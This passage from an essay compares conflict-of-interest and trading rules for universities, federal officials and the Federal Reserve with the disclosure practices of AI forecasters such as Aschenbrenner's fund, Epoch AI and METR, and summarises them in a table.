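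Universities usually assess researchers' financial conflicts case by case. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* requires researchers to report certain interests to the university, which can then let the work continue under conditions or require the researcher to give up the interest. The university therefore judges how serious the conflict is, while a forecaster who publishes on his own website has no one else to make that judgment.

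### Selling or stepping aside

American law goes further with public officials. Section 208 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime for an executive-branch employee to work on a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect his own finances or those of his spouse or minor children. He has to sell the asset, step aside or get a waiver. Small holdings are exempt, including up to $15,000 of listed shares in most cases that involve a specific company. If the government tells an official to sell, he can often postpone the tax on his gains by reinvesting in diversified funds or government bonds.

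The ban covers only a "particular matter". An official who owned Bloom Energy shares could not help decide on a permit for a Bloom power plant, but he could probably still help write a general forecast of the economy. Even the strictest ordinary conflict-of-interest law would therefore largely not apply to something like the 2024 essays.

The Federal Reserve's rules are a closer comparison, because its officials' public statements can move markets. In 2021 the presidents of its Dallas and Boston banks left after newspapers reported that they had traded actively during 2020, when the Fed was rescuing financial markets. The rules it adopted in 2022 bar senior officials from buying individual shares or funds that specialise in one industry, and from selling short or trading options. Officials must give 45 days' notice and get approval before trading the investments they may still own, and must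 keep what they buy for at least a year. Their regular financial disclosures list what they own, with values in broad ranges.

Aschenbrenner could not follow those rules and run a hedge fund. He could make a more limited promise, such as not trading a company's shares for 30 days after writing about it. That would rule out the kind of quick sale after a recommendation that got Capital Gains Research Bureau into trouble. But the promise would have been worthless in July 2026, when lenders were forcing the fund to sell, so it is credible only from a fund with little or no debt.

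Aschenbrenner has revealed far more about what he invests in than the AI forecasting groups have, mainly because the law requires it. *Situational Awareness' 13F Reveals an $11 Billion AI Bet That Unraveled* (Richmond, 2026) describes the fund's positions from its own filing, but it came out only after the fund had sold most of them. Nobody could write a similar article about the staff of the AI Futures Project or METR. Their private stakes are presumably tiny next to his, but readers can't check. He compares worst on trading limits, having announced none beyond those the law sets for every fund manager.

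| Forecaster or code | Interest named | Holdings listed | Amount given | Trading restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | yes, on the essay site's author page | US-listed positions each quarter, as the law requires | for those positions, but not for his own stake | no public limits beyond the law |
| AI Futures Project | main funder named, one large donor unnamed | no | no | no known public rule |
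| Epoch AI | yes, including its own AI shares | no | for donations, but not for contracts or shares | no known public rule |
| METR | donors and free computing credit named | no | no | not covered in its public summary |
| Metaculus | sponsors named, but not users' interests | no | no | no known public rule on AI shares |
| International AI Safety Report | contributors' institutions named | no | no | no known public rule |
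| Citrini Research | in an interview after shares fell | to paying subscribers | not in the free essay's preface | no known public rule |
| Transformer | yes, in the article | no | no | staff may not own shares it covers or AI funds |
| American Economic Association | yes, including a partner's interests | not specifically | no, only whether payments reach $10,000 | no |
| Medical journals' standard form | yes | yes, if related to the work | no | no |
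| Senior Federal Reserve officials | yes | yes | in broad ranges | yes, with 45 days' notice and a one-year minimum holding period |
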